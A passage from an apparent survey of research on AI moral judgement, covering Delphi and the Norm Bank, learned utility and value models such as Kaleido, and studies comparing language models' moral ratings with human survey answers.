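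Delphi was right about 88.7% of the 259 situations. GPT-3 was right about 72.6% when given 30 examples and 75.4% when given three. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 percentage points, which compares Delphi with the 30-example version, but the lead over GPT-3's best result was 13.3 points. In their tests, adding a circumstance always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi responds to circumstances rather than repeating its verdict on the basic act. However, the people who built the model also wrote the situations, which are short and mostly have an obvious answer.

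### The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4

The 2025 article compares Delphi's score of 92.8% with GPT-3's scores of 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples. Delphi's score and the 82.8% are averages of human ratings, but the 60.2% is the average of two automatic class scores, 52.3% and 68.1%. On the automatic measure, GPT-3 with 30 examples averages about 76% and Delphi about 96%. The examples therefore improved GPT-3's score by about 15 points, rather than the 23-point difference between its two published scores.

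In the test without examples, the researchers added a different ending to the situation for each class, such as a sentence calling the action good, ethical and moral. They took the class whose text was most predictable to GPT-3 as its answer. On free-form questions, this method did worse than always choosing the most common class when there were two classes, and only slightly better when there were three. Because the method is indirect, the low scores are weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked moral knowledge.

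The larger difficulty is that Delphi had learned the conventions of the dataset that supplied the test. From more than a million examples, it had learned the odd grammar of the templates, which acts the labels treat as discretionary, and the opinions of particular crowdworkers. Among the 30 yes/no examples that the researchers showed GPT-3, the correct response is to agree that it's always good to follow someone's advice, and that friends are expected to lie and say you look good. A model could reasonably reject both statements, but it would lose marks in this test for doing so.

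The human ratings give an idea of how much the conventions matter. On free-form questions, Delphi leads GPT-3 with 30 examples by 24.6 points when answers are scored by two classes, but by only 7.3 points when people rate the phrases. GPT-3 often wrote phrases that people found plausible even though their class was wrong by the Norm Bank's standards. Lenient raters could account for some of this. On yes/no questions, Delphi's lead is 15.8 points by class and still 12.7 by human rating, so its advantage there doesn't come mainly from scoring by class.

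Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. GPT-3 scored higher with examples, at 82.8%, even though GPT-4 is much more capable. The measures may differ here too, but GPT-3's higher score is what one would expect if examples mainly show a model how the dataset words and classifies its answers.

These results support the conclusion that general training had not taught the models to predict Norm Bank labels as well as a model trained on them. Jiang and colleagues go further than the results support when they infer that general training gives language models only a limited moral sense, and that researchers need to teach morality explicitly. A fairer test would give every model the same number of examples, or ask raters to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, so their scores also don't show how current models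 would do.

### Delphi as a part of other systems

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether moral training helps with tasks the Norm Bank was not designed for, including hate speech detection. They fine-tuned Delphi, UNICORN and T5 on small samples from two datasets, Dynahate and Latent Hatred. The published improvements are relative to the best competitor's score, so the table gives the scores themselves. The Dynahate scores are F1 scores multiplied by 100, and the Latent Hatred scores are percentages correct.

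| Training data | Test data | Delphi | UNICORN | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynahate, all four rounds | Dynahate, all four rounds | 82.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Dynahate, first round | Dynahate, later rounds | 67.6 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | 71.0 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Dynahate, first round | Latent Hatred | 69.4 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The second row is the most useful result, because Dynahate's annotators made its later rounds progressively harder, and a practical filter has to cope with insults its designers have not yet seen. Delphi leads by 5.3 points there. On a different dataset, its lead shrinks to 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. Delphi's advantage may also have little to do with moral judgement in general, because it had already trained on more than 22,000 examples from Social Bias Frames, many of them offensive posts, and the other two models had not.

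The other task was writing stories. A smaller language model, GPT-2, received the first sentence of a story and proposed five possible next sentences. Delphi scored the story so far with each candidate added:

score = p(positive) − p(negative)

The program kept the highest-scoring candidate, or chose one at random if several scored above 0.999, and repeated this until the story had five sentences. Annotators then rated 100 stories for qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty, and for how well things turned out for the characters.

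Stories might seem more moral just because they are happy, so Jiang and colleagues also ran the program with a classifier of positive and negative emotion instead of Delphi. The stories written with Delphi scored 51.3 for care, compared with 39.3 for those written with the emotion classifier and 32.7 for the better of two standard methods that use no scorer. The quality of the language was about the same with Delphi as with the emotion classifier. In one story, a boy called Javier notices children playing handball near his house. With Delphi, he asks his parents whether he can join in, and they end up proud of him. With the emotion classifier, he is the best player and is happy to have made the others jealous. Delphi's advantage over the emotion classifier was statistically significant for care, fairness and the effect on characters, but not for loyalty or nobility.

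The scoring rule depends on how Delphi separates "positive" from "discretionary", which the 93.5% accuracy figure does not measure. Suppose Delphi gives one sentence a 60% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative, and another a 20% chance of being positive and no chance of being negative. The scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the program picks the first despite its 10% chance of being negative. This rule may suit writing uplifting stories, but it would be a poor one for a system whose main task is to avoid harm.

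Delphi's training transferred to other moral questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, it outperformed T5 and UNICORN on all five parts. Later, researchers including some of Delphi's makers used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make dialogue systems safer.

### Newer models on the Norm Bank

More recent work suggests that language models may not need a million moral examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four models with published weights (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2) on 2,024 items from the Norm Bank. Each item was a claim to mark true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."

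They used a method called internal coherence maximization, which assigns labels to all the claims without any human answers. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = sum of log p(label | its claim, all other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The penalty applies when, for example, "reading a friend's diary is wrong" and "reading a friend's diary is fine" are both marked true. The search starts from a few random labels, proposes changes and keeps those that improve the score. It occasionally accepts a lower-scoring set of labels so that it doesn't get stuck.

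With this procedure, all four models produced labels that agreed with the Norm Bank at least 81% of the time. The smaller Llama model had been barely better than chance when asked directly. The developers' chatbot versions of the models also scored lower than the new method, even with many examples in their input. Alizadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own labels, and three of the four did slightly better than when fine-tuned on human labels.

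These results suggest that models learn much of what the Norm Bank records from ordinary text, even if they answer direct questions poorly. Training on the Norm Bank's labels may still help. Delphi's 98.0% on yes/no questions is far above 81%, although the samples differ and Delphi had hundreds of times more labelled examples. Part of that gap may come from the crowdworkers' particular opinions, which no model could work out from general knowledge. The four models also date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion weights, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would score. Researchers who want to test those models on the same questions can request the Norm Bank through a form in the code repository for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues. The repository also contains the project's training and evaluation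 code.

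## Learning scores and values instead of verdicts

A model that outputs only "wrong" or "acceptable" would probably accept both returning a friend's diary unread and leaving it where it is. It wouldn't help anyone choose between the two, or choose the least bad option when all of them are wrong.

The probability behind a verdict doesn't solve this problem. Delphi's story-writing program used Delphi's probabilities as a score, but a 99% probability of "wrong" measures certainty about the label, not the seriousness of the act. People agree more readily that stealing a colleague's lunch is wrong than that helping a dying relative end their life is wrong, although far more is at stake in the second case. To choose between actions, a system needs either a score that ranks them or the considerations for and against each one.

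### A utility function from ranked pairs

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained a network to produce such a score for the utilitarian part of ETHICS. The score, U(s), represents how pleasant a scenario s is for the person in it. Crowdworkers wrote scenarios and ranked them as a typical person in the United States would. For instance, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a pod of laundry detergent. Seven other workers then ranked each neighbouring pair again, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison, which left about 23,000 pairs.

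The network computes U for each scenario separately. The logistic function, written σ, then turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people rank s₁ above s₂:

P(s₁ above s₂) = σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

This is the logistic choice model again, with a language model supplying the totals instead of a weighted list of factors. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, which here is the order that people chose. If they ranked s₁ higher, it is

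loss = −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

As before, the correction is proportional to the target minus the output, which is 1 − P. It raises U(s₁) and lowers U(s₂). When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 and 1 − P is 0.5. If s₁ already leads by 2, these values fall to 0.13 and 0.12. If s₁ trails by 2, they rise to 2.13 and 0.88. Training requires only the order of each pair, not a correct score for any scenario.

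The language model RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned in this way, correctly ordered 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs and 62.9% of a harder set, which the researchers had selected because smaller models did badly on it. Guessing would score 50%.

### What the learned scale measures

RoBERTa-large gave "I won $100,000" a score of 15.2, "I won $101,000" a score of 14.9, and "I won $101,101" a score of only 11.5. The difference of 0.3 between the first two implies a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%, that winning $100,000 is more pleasant than winning $101,000, which is close to a tie. The difference of 3.7 between the first and third implies a 98% probability that winning $100,000 is more pleasant than winning $101,101.

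Hendrycks and colleagues published other errors of this kind. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. Saving 1000 people's lives scored 7.7, but writing the number as 1,000 raised the score to 8.8. Going from 1,000 lives to 1,000,000 added only about 0.5. "Everyone on Earth died" scored higher than a severe car accident. These scores follow the wording more closely than the quantities it describes. The network also has no way to reject an input, so the random keystrokes "jdkfjlsd" received −1.8, slightly below holding one's breath for ten minutes. A test made of ordinary pairs would contain few such cases, so a network could make all these errors and still have good accuracy.

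Even a network that ordered every pair correctly would not show how much better one scenario is than another. The researchers kept a single agreed order for each pair, so widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, whether the better scenario is slightly or much better. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Admiration for an ice sculpture scored 6.9, and pouring water to do the dishes scored −0.2. An even chance of the dishes or the $100,000 prize averages 7.5, more than the sculpture. If the prize scored 10 instead, the three scenarios would keep their order but the gamble would average 4.9, less than the sculpture, and the rankings give no way to tell which scale is right.

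The scores are also based only on workers' rankings of how pleasant scenarios were for the person in them. In a trolley problem, pulling a lever that saves three people but kills one scored −4.6, and not pulling it scored −7.9. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this result as consistent with utilitarianism, but it may mean only that standing by is more distressing.

Chatbot developers use similar data to train reward models, which Alizadeh and colleagues describe as networks that map text to a single number, usually learned from people's choices between two replies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models with published weights. The models differed along several dimensions of human value depending on the language model each was built from. A score learned from human comparisons can therefore reflect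 values that came from the original language model rather than from the people who made the comparisons.

A single scale also assumes that judgements are transitive: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. If someone also judged C worse than A, no assignment of numbers could represent all three judgements. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that human moral judgements are transitive. They then tested five language models by asking which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of the 60 sets of cases (12 per model), one ranking matched the model's more probable answer to every pair. Only eight sets met this standard when each answer also needed a probability of at least 90%. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

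Wasson and colleagues found that averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking of values. They did not let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have changed the answers. Still, a scale fitted to a language model's averaged choices may show a hierarchy that the model's individual choices do not follow.

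### Naming the values at stake

One number per scenario doesn't show why one option ranks above another. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built a model called Kaleido that lists the considerations on each side. They divide these into values (goods that people pursue), rights (claims that people have against others) and duties (obligations that people owe). For the situation "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", its four tasks work as follows:

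| Task | Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Which value, right or duty matters here? | Honesty |
| Relevance | Does this value bear on the situation? | Honesty: yes; economic well-being: no |
| Valence | Does it support or oppose the act, or could it do either? | Honesty opposes; the friend's well-being supports |
| Explanation | How does it relate to the act? | Honesty may favour telling the truth even if it hurts |

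The training data, ValuePrism, began with 1.3 million situations that visitors had typed into Delphi's public page. After filtering, 31,000 remained. GPT-4 wrote about 218,000 values, rights and duties for them, roughly seven per situation, with an explanation and a valence for each. People only assessed what GPT-4 had written.

Those assessments were favourable. Three crowdworkers checked each item in a 10% sample, and all three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the valences. When asked to add anything missing, workers made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time, though this may partly be because leaving a box empty takes less effort than thinking of a new value. Another 613 people, recruited with attention to marginalised groups, marked which items they agreed with in 100 situations. Sorensen and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups,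 but all the participants were in the United States.

Approving a value on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so these checks show that people find GPT-4's lists reasonable, but not that they would have raised the same considerations or given them the same importance. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) also used a model to identify values and people to check them. For its later dataset, *AIRiskDilemmas*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the values behind each action, and annotators checked 150 dilemmas. On average, they gave a rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions.

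Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido from Flan-T5, a later version of T5, in five sizes. To describe a new situation, the full system generates 100 candidate items, removes those with low relevance scores and then removes near-repetitions. Human judges preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's in 58.3% of comparisons, partly because they liked longer lists. A version of the 3-billion-weight model that produced five items on average won 39.0% of comparisons, while one that produced 11 won 58.0%. The relevance filter also helped, since the same model without it won only 51.9% with lists of about 11 items.

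Kaleido is much less reliable at judging how relevant a value is. Its training data labels a value relevant to a situation if GPT-4 wrote it for that situation, and irrelevant if it was written for a different one. Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people about each of 700 items and compared the share who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31, and the largest model had the lowest. With a correlation of 0.3, the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in that share.

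### Adding up the values

The relevance scores become important when Kaleido has to produce a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues combine the values into an overall valence for an action a:

V(a) = sum of R(v | a) × V(v | a)

R is the relevance of value v to the action, and V(v | a) is its valence. In an invented example where support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, honesty opposes the lie with relevance 0.9 and the friend's well-being supports it with relevance 0.8. The total is −0.1, which is slightly against lying. A user can see how each value contributed to the total and set the weight of any value to zero.

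The total depends on how the list divides up the considerations. If Kaleido also listed trustworthiness, with relevance 0.7, the total would fall to −0.8, although trustworthiness largely repeats honesty. Kaleido's published output for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road" has this problem. It lists one supporting value, efficiency, and six opposing items, three of which are nearly the same consideration: rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. Counting these three against the action also seems mistaken if the maximum speed is the legal limit. The filter for repetitions compares the texts of the items, so it can miss one idea expressed in different words.

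Sorensen and colleagues tested these totals on verdicts from Delphi's Norm Bank without training Kaleido on them. Kaleido was right 77.9% of the time on the ETHICS portion and 75.4% on Moral Stories, where always giving the most common answer scores about 50%. On Social Chemistry 101 it scored 48.2%, barely above the 46.7% for the most common answer, and 63.0% after a simple recalibration. Delphi, which was trained on such verdicts, scored 86.2%, 86.5% and 78.0% on the three datasets. The list of values therefore helps predict verdicts, but much less well than training on them. The totals may also help identify controversial cases, since uncertain totals tended to coincide with cases that Social Chemistry's annotators had marked as controversial.

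### Predicting people's answers from their values

Two people can accept the same values but weigh them differently. To account for this, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to read some of a person's survey answers and write a short description of the person's values. It then fine-tunes a second model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to predict the person's remaining answers from that description.

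They measured how informative a description is by how much it lowers the held-out loss compared with knowing nothing about the person. On the four largest datasets, the best descriptions achieved more than 70% of the reduction achieved by showing the model the person's answers directly. For instance, if the answers lowered the loss from 0.70 to 0.60, the best description would lower it to below 0.63. Age, gender and other demographic facts helped little, except in a survey of political opinions. The descriptions also change predictions in understandable ways. The model put a 92% probability on a person judging it moral to choose not to get a vaccine if they were described as believing strongly in individual liberty, and a 94% probability on them judging it immoral if they were described as prioritizing the collective good.

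This is the strongest recent result for a value model trained on human answers, but those answers concern political opinions, hate speech and toxic language. The moral judgements, including the vaccine example, come from ValuePrism. The researchers treated each ValuePrism value as a respondent, so GPT-4 supplied those labels too.

Differences between people in the same country are a good reason to model people individually. *DVMap* (2026) analysed the World Values Survey and found that answers to nearly half of the questions varied widely within the United States. For some kinds of value, religion, income or occupation predicted answers much better than country did. But training on human answers doesn't guarantee more humanlike moral ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that Centaur, a language model further trained on human answers, rated reworded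 moral scenarios much like the original model.

### Morality ratings as a reward

A learning agent can use ratings as feedback on its actions instead of predicting them. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) rewrote 50 scenarios from ETHICS as actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100. At each of 1,000 steps, a simulated agent chose one of ten actions and received that action's average rating, plus random noise, as a reward. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions while learning, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

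The agent estimated the reward of an untried action from similar actions it had tried:

estimate = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the rewards received, K the similarities among the tried actions, and K* their similarities to the new one. Unlike Kaleido's sum, this formula gives less weight to repeated evidence. Suppose two thefts each received a reward 40 points below the midpoint, and a new action has a similarity of 0.6 to both. If the two thefts were unrelated to each other, the estimate would be 48 points below the midpoint. If their similarity to each other were 0.9, the estimate would be 25 points below, about the same as from one theft alone.

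Wynn and colleagues took similarities from 20 language models and compared them with similarity ratings from another 200 people. On the untried actions, agents with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards (a correlation of 0.63) and chose fewer actions rated below 50 (−0.69). Performance also improved when the researchers gradually replaced a model's similarities with the human ones, which is better evidence than the correlations that human-like similarities cause the improvement. A control agent that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions chose bad actions about 438 times in 1,000 on the untried actions, compared with 18 for an agent using human similarities.

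There is weaker evidence that human-like similarities make learning itself safer. During the learning phase, their correlation with reward was only 0.36, and agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions rated just below 50 and that severely bad ones became rarer. Their cut-off counts mildly and severely bad actions the same. Verdicts lose the same information, which makes them inadequate for choosing between actions.

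Ratings also leave the choice of moral standard to the people who supply them. *MoralReason* (2025) instead rewards a language model for decisions and reasoning that fit a named theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

### Comparing actions in the same situation

A useful score must distinguish between the options available in the same situation, which is harder than separating good acts from bad ones across a whole dataset. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21,977 described actions, each paired with one of 8,444 images. Three people rated each action from 1 to 5 for how acceptable it was in the pictured situation. In one image, an older stranger offers an opened bottle of water to someone who is visibly overheated. Taking the water is acceptable enough, but pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle is not.

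Park and colleagues prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, for ratings without training them on human ratings. On a standard measure of ranking across the dataset, which runs from 0 to 1, every model scored between 0.93 and 0.95. The researchers then took pairs of actions for the same image whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. The models ordered only 53% to 62% of these pairs correctly (guessing would give 50%), while one human rater, compared with the other two, ordered 71.8% correctly. Some of the models' shortfall comes from having to answer in whole numbers, which led to ties that counted as half right.

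## Using general-purpose language models as predictors

Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million labelled examples to answer questions such as "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" Anyone can now ask a general-purpose chatbot the same question without collecting labels. Whether a specially trained model is still worth building depends on what a researcher wants to predict. General-purpose models come close to people's average ratings of ordinary cases, but they are less reliable at predicting how people's opinions divide and how a judgement changes when one detail of a case changes.

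### Four ways to get a prediction

In direct prompting, the researcher asks the model about a scenario. This needs no survey, so it suits early work such as trying out draft scenarios before paying respondents. The wording matters because the researcher can request either a verdict ("Is it wrong?") or a forecast ("What share of American adults would call it wrong?").

A researcher who has a few dozen human answers can put some of them in the prompt as examples. The model's weights stay the same, but the examples show how respondents used the scale. This helps most when the answer format is unusual.

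Label-free elicitation, the method that Alizadeh and colleagues applied to the Norm Bank, searches for the set of labels in which a model can best predict each label from the others. It works on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as a chatbot. It is useful when nobody has collected labels, but it can't target a particular population because it uses no answers from that population.

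Fine-tuning on survey answers makes sense when the respondents differ from the people whose writing dominates the training text, or when the survey's format is too unfamiliar to convey with a few examples. Computing is no longer a serious obstacle. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports fine-tuning 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on 10.7 million answers from psychology experiments. Each took between 3 and 49 hours on one graphics processor. Collecting the answers is likely to cost far more than the computing.

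All four methods need human answers for testing, including the one that needs none for training.

### When people allow an exception

An early test was about when people think it is all right to break a rule. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced *MoralExceptQA*, a set of 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with a neighbour's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against "cannonballing" into the pool.

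Small changes to a case had large effects on the answers. Only 5% of respondents would let someone skip an airport line because their flight leaves in three hours, but 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first. Only 3% would accept a man breaking all his neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% would accept him painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise kill the man's son.

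A program that always answered "no" matched the majority in 61% of cases. Delphi also scored 61%, so more than a million training examples gave it almost no advantage here. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, scored 64%. In nearly all of their errors, both models followed the rule when most people would have broken it.

Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. This raised its F1 score, weighted by class size, from 54 to 64, but its accuracy only from 64% to 66%. It mainly replaced some overly strict errors with overly lenient ones. The model's predictions of how respondents would divide got worse, with cross-entropy rising from 1.59 to 3.20. Predicting 50% for every case would have scored 0.69.

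### High correlations with average ratings

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a much more favourable result, a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios and average human ratings. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The prompt contained another 16 scenarios as examples.

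Dillion and colleagues called this "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse in cases where intuitions conflict. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and it failed to condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team.

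A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or position. If people's average ratings of three acts are −2, 0 and 2 and a model's ratings are −4, 0 and 4, r is a perfect 1, even though the model is off by two points on two of the acts.

The choice of scenarios also affects r. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and are unrelated to the human averages, which have a standard deviation of s. Then

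r = s ÷ √(s² + 0.8²)

In a collection that runs from murder to rescue, s might be 2.5, which gives an r of 0.95. In a collection of petty discourtesies, s might be 0.8, and the same errors give an r of 0.71. A correlation of 0.95 over a wide range is therefore good evidence that a model can tell terrible acts from admirable ones, but weak evidence that it can rank two similar acts. For example, the models that Park and colleagues tested on images ranked actions well across the dataset but poorly within a single scene.

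Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 940 people rated 60 situations. Ratings from two OpenAI models correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because an average over many people can take far more values than a single rating.

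### The rewording test

A model might also score well on published scenarios because they were in its training text. Two of the five papers behind the 2023 result are collections that psychologists reuse, so their scenarios, and perhaps the ratings, could have been included. Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios, but such a check can't rule out that a model was trained on many similar sentences along with people's reactions to them. That training helps prediction except when a new case resembles a familiar one in wording but not in meaning.

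In the August 2025 version of *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues tested this. They took 30 scenarios from the 2023 study and changed a few words in each, which altered its meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 to +4. Four language models rated both sets after reading some rated examples and the instructions given to the human participants, which warned that odd wording was not a mistake.

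| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People gave an average rating of 2.6 to campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners, and −1.35 when "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully". GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.86 and 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, its ratings of the reworded text correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the original text, but at only 0.53 with their ratings of the reworded text. This would be expected if the model treated each reworded sentence as the familiar original.

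Some of the fall in r occurred because most of the reworded scenarios had human averages within about two points of neutral. A narrower range of averages lowers r even if a model's errors stay the same size, but it can't account for a five-point error about the prisoners.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the 2023 study, replies that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." It also reports a new test in which 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 72 published scenarios and 72 new ones, which varied the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability and the agent's intention. Correlations between model and human ratings were 0.97 to 0.98 for the published scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones.

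Both tests included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Their correlations were about 0.5 on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios and at least 0.89 on the new ones, so the difference comes mostly from the scenarios rather than from better models. A high correlation evidently doesn't require memory of published text. The objection about nonsense is fair for the kitten scenario but doesn't apply to the one about prisoners, which is clear. Together, the two tests suggest that models predict average ratings well for new cases but can miss a decisive word in an otherwise familiar sentence.

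The 2026 results again show that a high correlation does not guarantee accurate predictions. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's predictions were therefore typically off by about one point on the nine-point scale, while two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average.

Dillion and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 on a survey of family values in 32 countries, whose results became public in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. The correlation between the predicted and actual averages for each country and question was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. The models could not have memorised these results, which may explain part of the drop, but predicting attitudes to family life across 32 countries is also a different task from predicting Americans'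 ratings of single acts.

### Circumstances that change the verdict

The rewording test changed what people did in a scenario. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, instead kept the choice the same and added a reason to break a rule. One dilemma is whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save hostages. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote up to three variations. The consequentialist variation spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, the emotional one described the victims' suffering vividly, and the relational one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. The researchers measured the effect as

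shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, asking about each version 60 times in different formats. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction, by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences. On average, the models instead shifted most for consequences and least for relationships.

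How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether its answers shifted as people's did. Sauter and Schirmer sorted answers into three classes: break the rule, keep it, or divided. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell in the same class as people's on 65% of the original dilemmas, compared with 35% for OpenHermes, a small open model. Yet for consequences and suffering, the shifts in OpenHermes's answers correlated more strongly with people's (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61) than GPT-4o-mini's did (0.40 and 0.50).

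The survey is too small to support finer comparisons. Each person saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, so if everyone judged all 20 dilemmas, about 33 people judged each version. The human shift for a single dilemma would then have a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the average shifts. Noise in the human answers could cause many of the low correlations.

### What a chatbot's answer contains

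A chatbot's verdict is a mixture of two things. A base model's answers reflect what people tend to write. Developers then train it further to give replies that earn a high reward, often a score from a reward model. In one standard form of this training, the ideal result is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original predictions.

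Suppose a base model assigns an 80% probability to "wrong" as the judgement on reading a friend's diary, β is 1, and the reward for "wrong" is two points higher than for "acceptable". The odds of "wrong" rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, and its probability rises to 97%. If the reward for "acceptable" were two points higher instead, the probability of "wrong" would fall to 35%. Neither figure is a forecast of what a survey would find, and nobody can tell from the chatbot's answer how much of it comes from prediction and how much from the reward.

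*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) measured the effect of this further training on a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. It compared each base model with its further-trained versions by their loss on participants' answers. The base model predicted the answers better in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but it has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training makes answers less varied, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also became worse at picking the answer people gave. Since the experiments cover much more than morality, the size of the effect on moral judgements is uncertain.

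The mismatch also appears in trolley-type moral dilemmas, though these do not show its cause. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, including whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They repeated each dilemma 25 to 100 times and compared the models' choices with those of human participants in earlier research. The models were substantially more willing than people to make the utilitarian choice of sacrificing one person to save several.

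Engel and colleagues then told the models which moral theory to apply. GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 largely ignored an instruction to reason deontologically, that is, to treat some acts as wrong however many lives they save. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two theories when told to. The 2026 journal version adds four models from other developers. Its abstract, quoted by the economist Roth (2026) in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias. The gap between models and people therefore depends on the model, and naming a theory in the prompt does not reliably close it.

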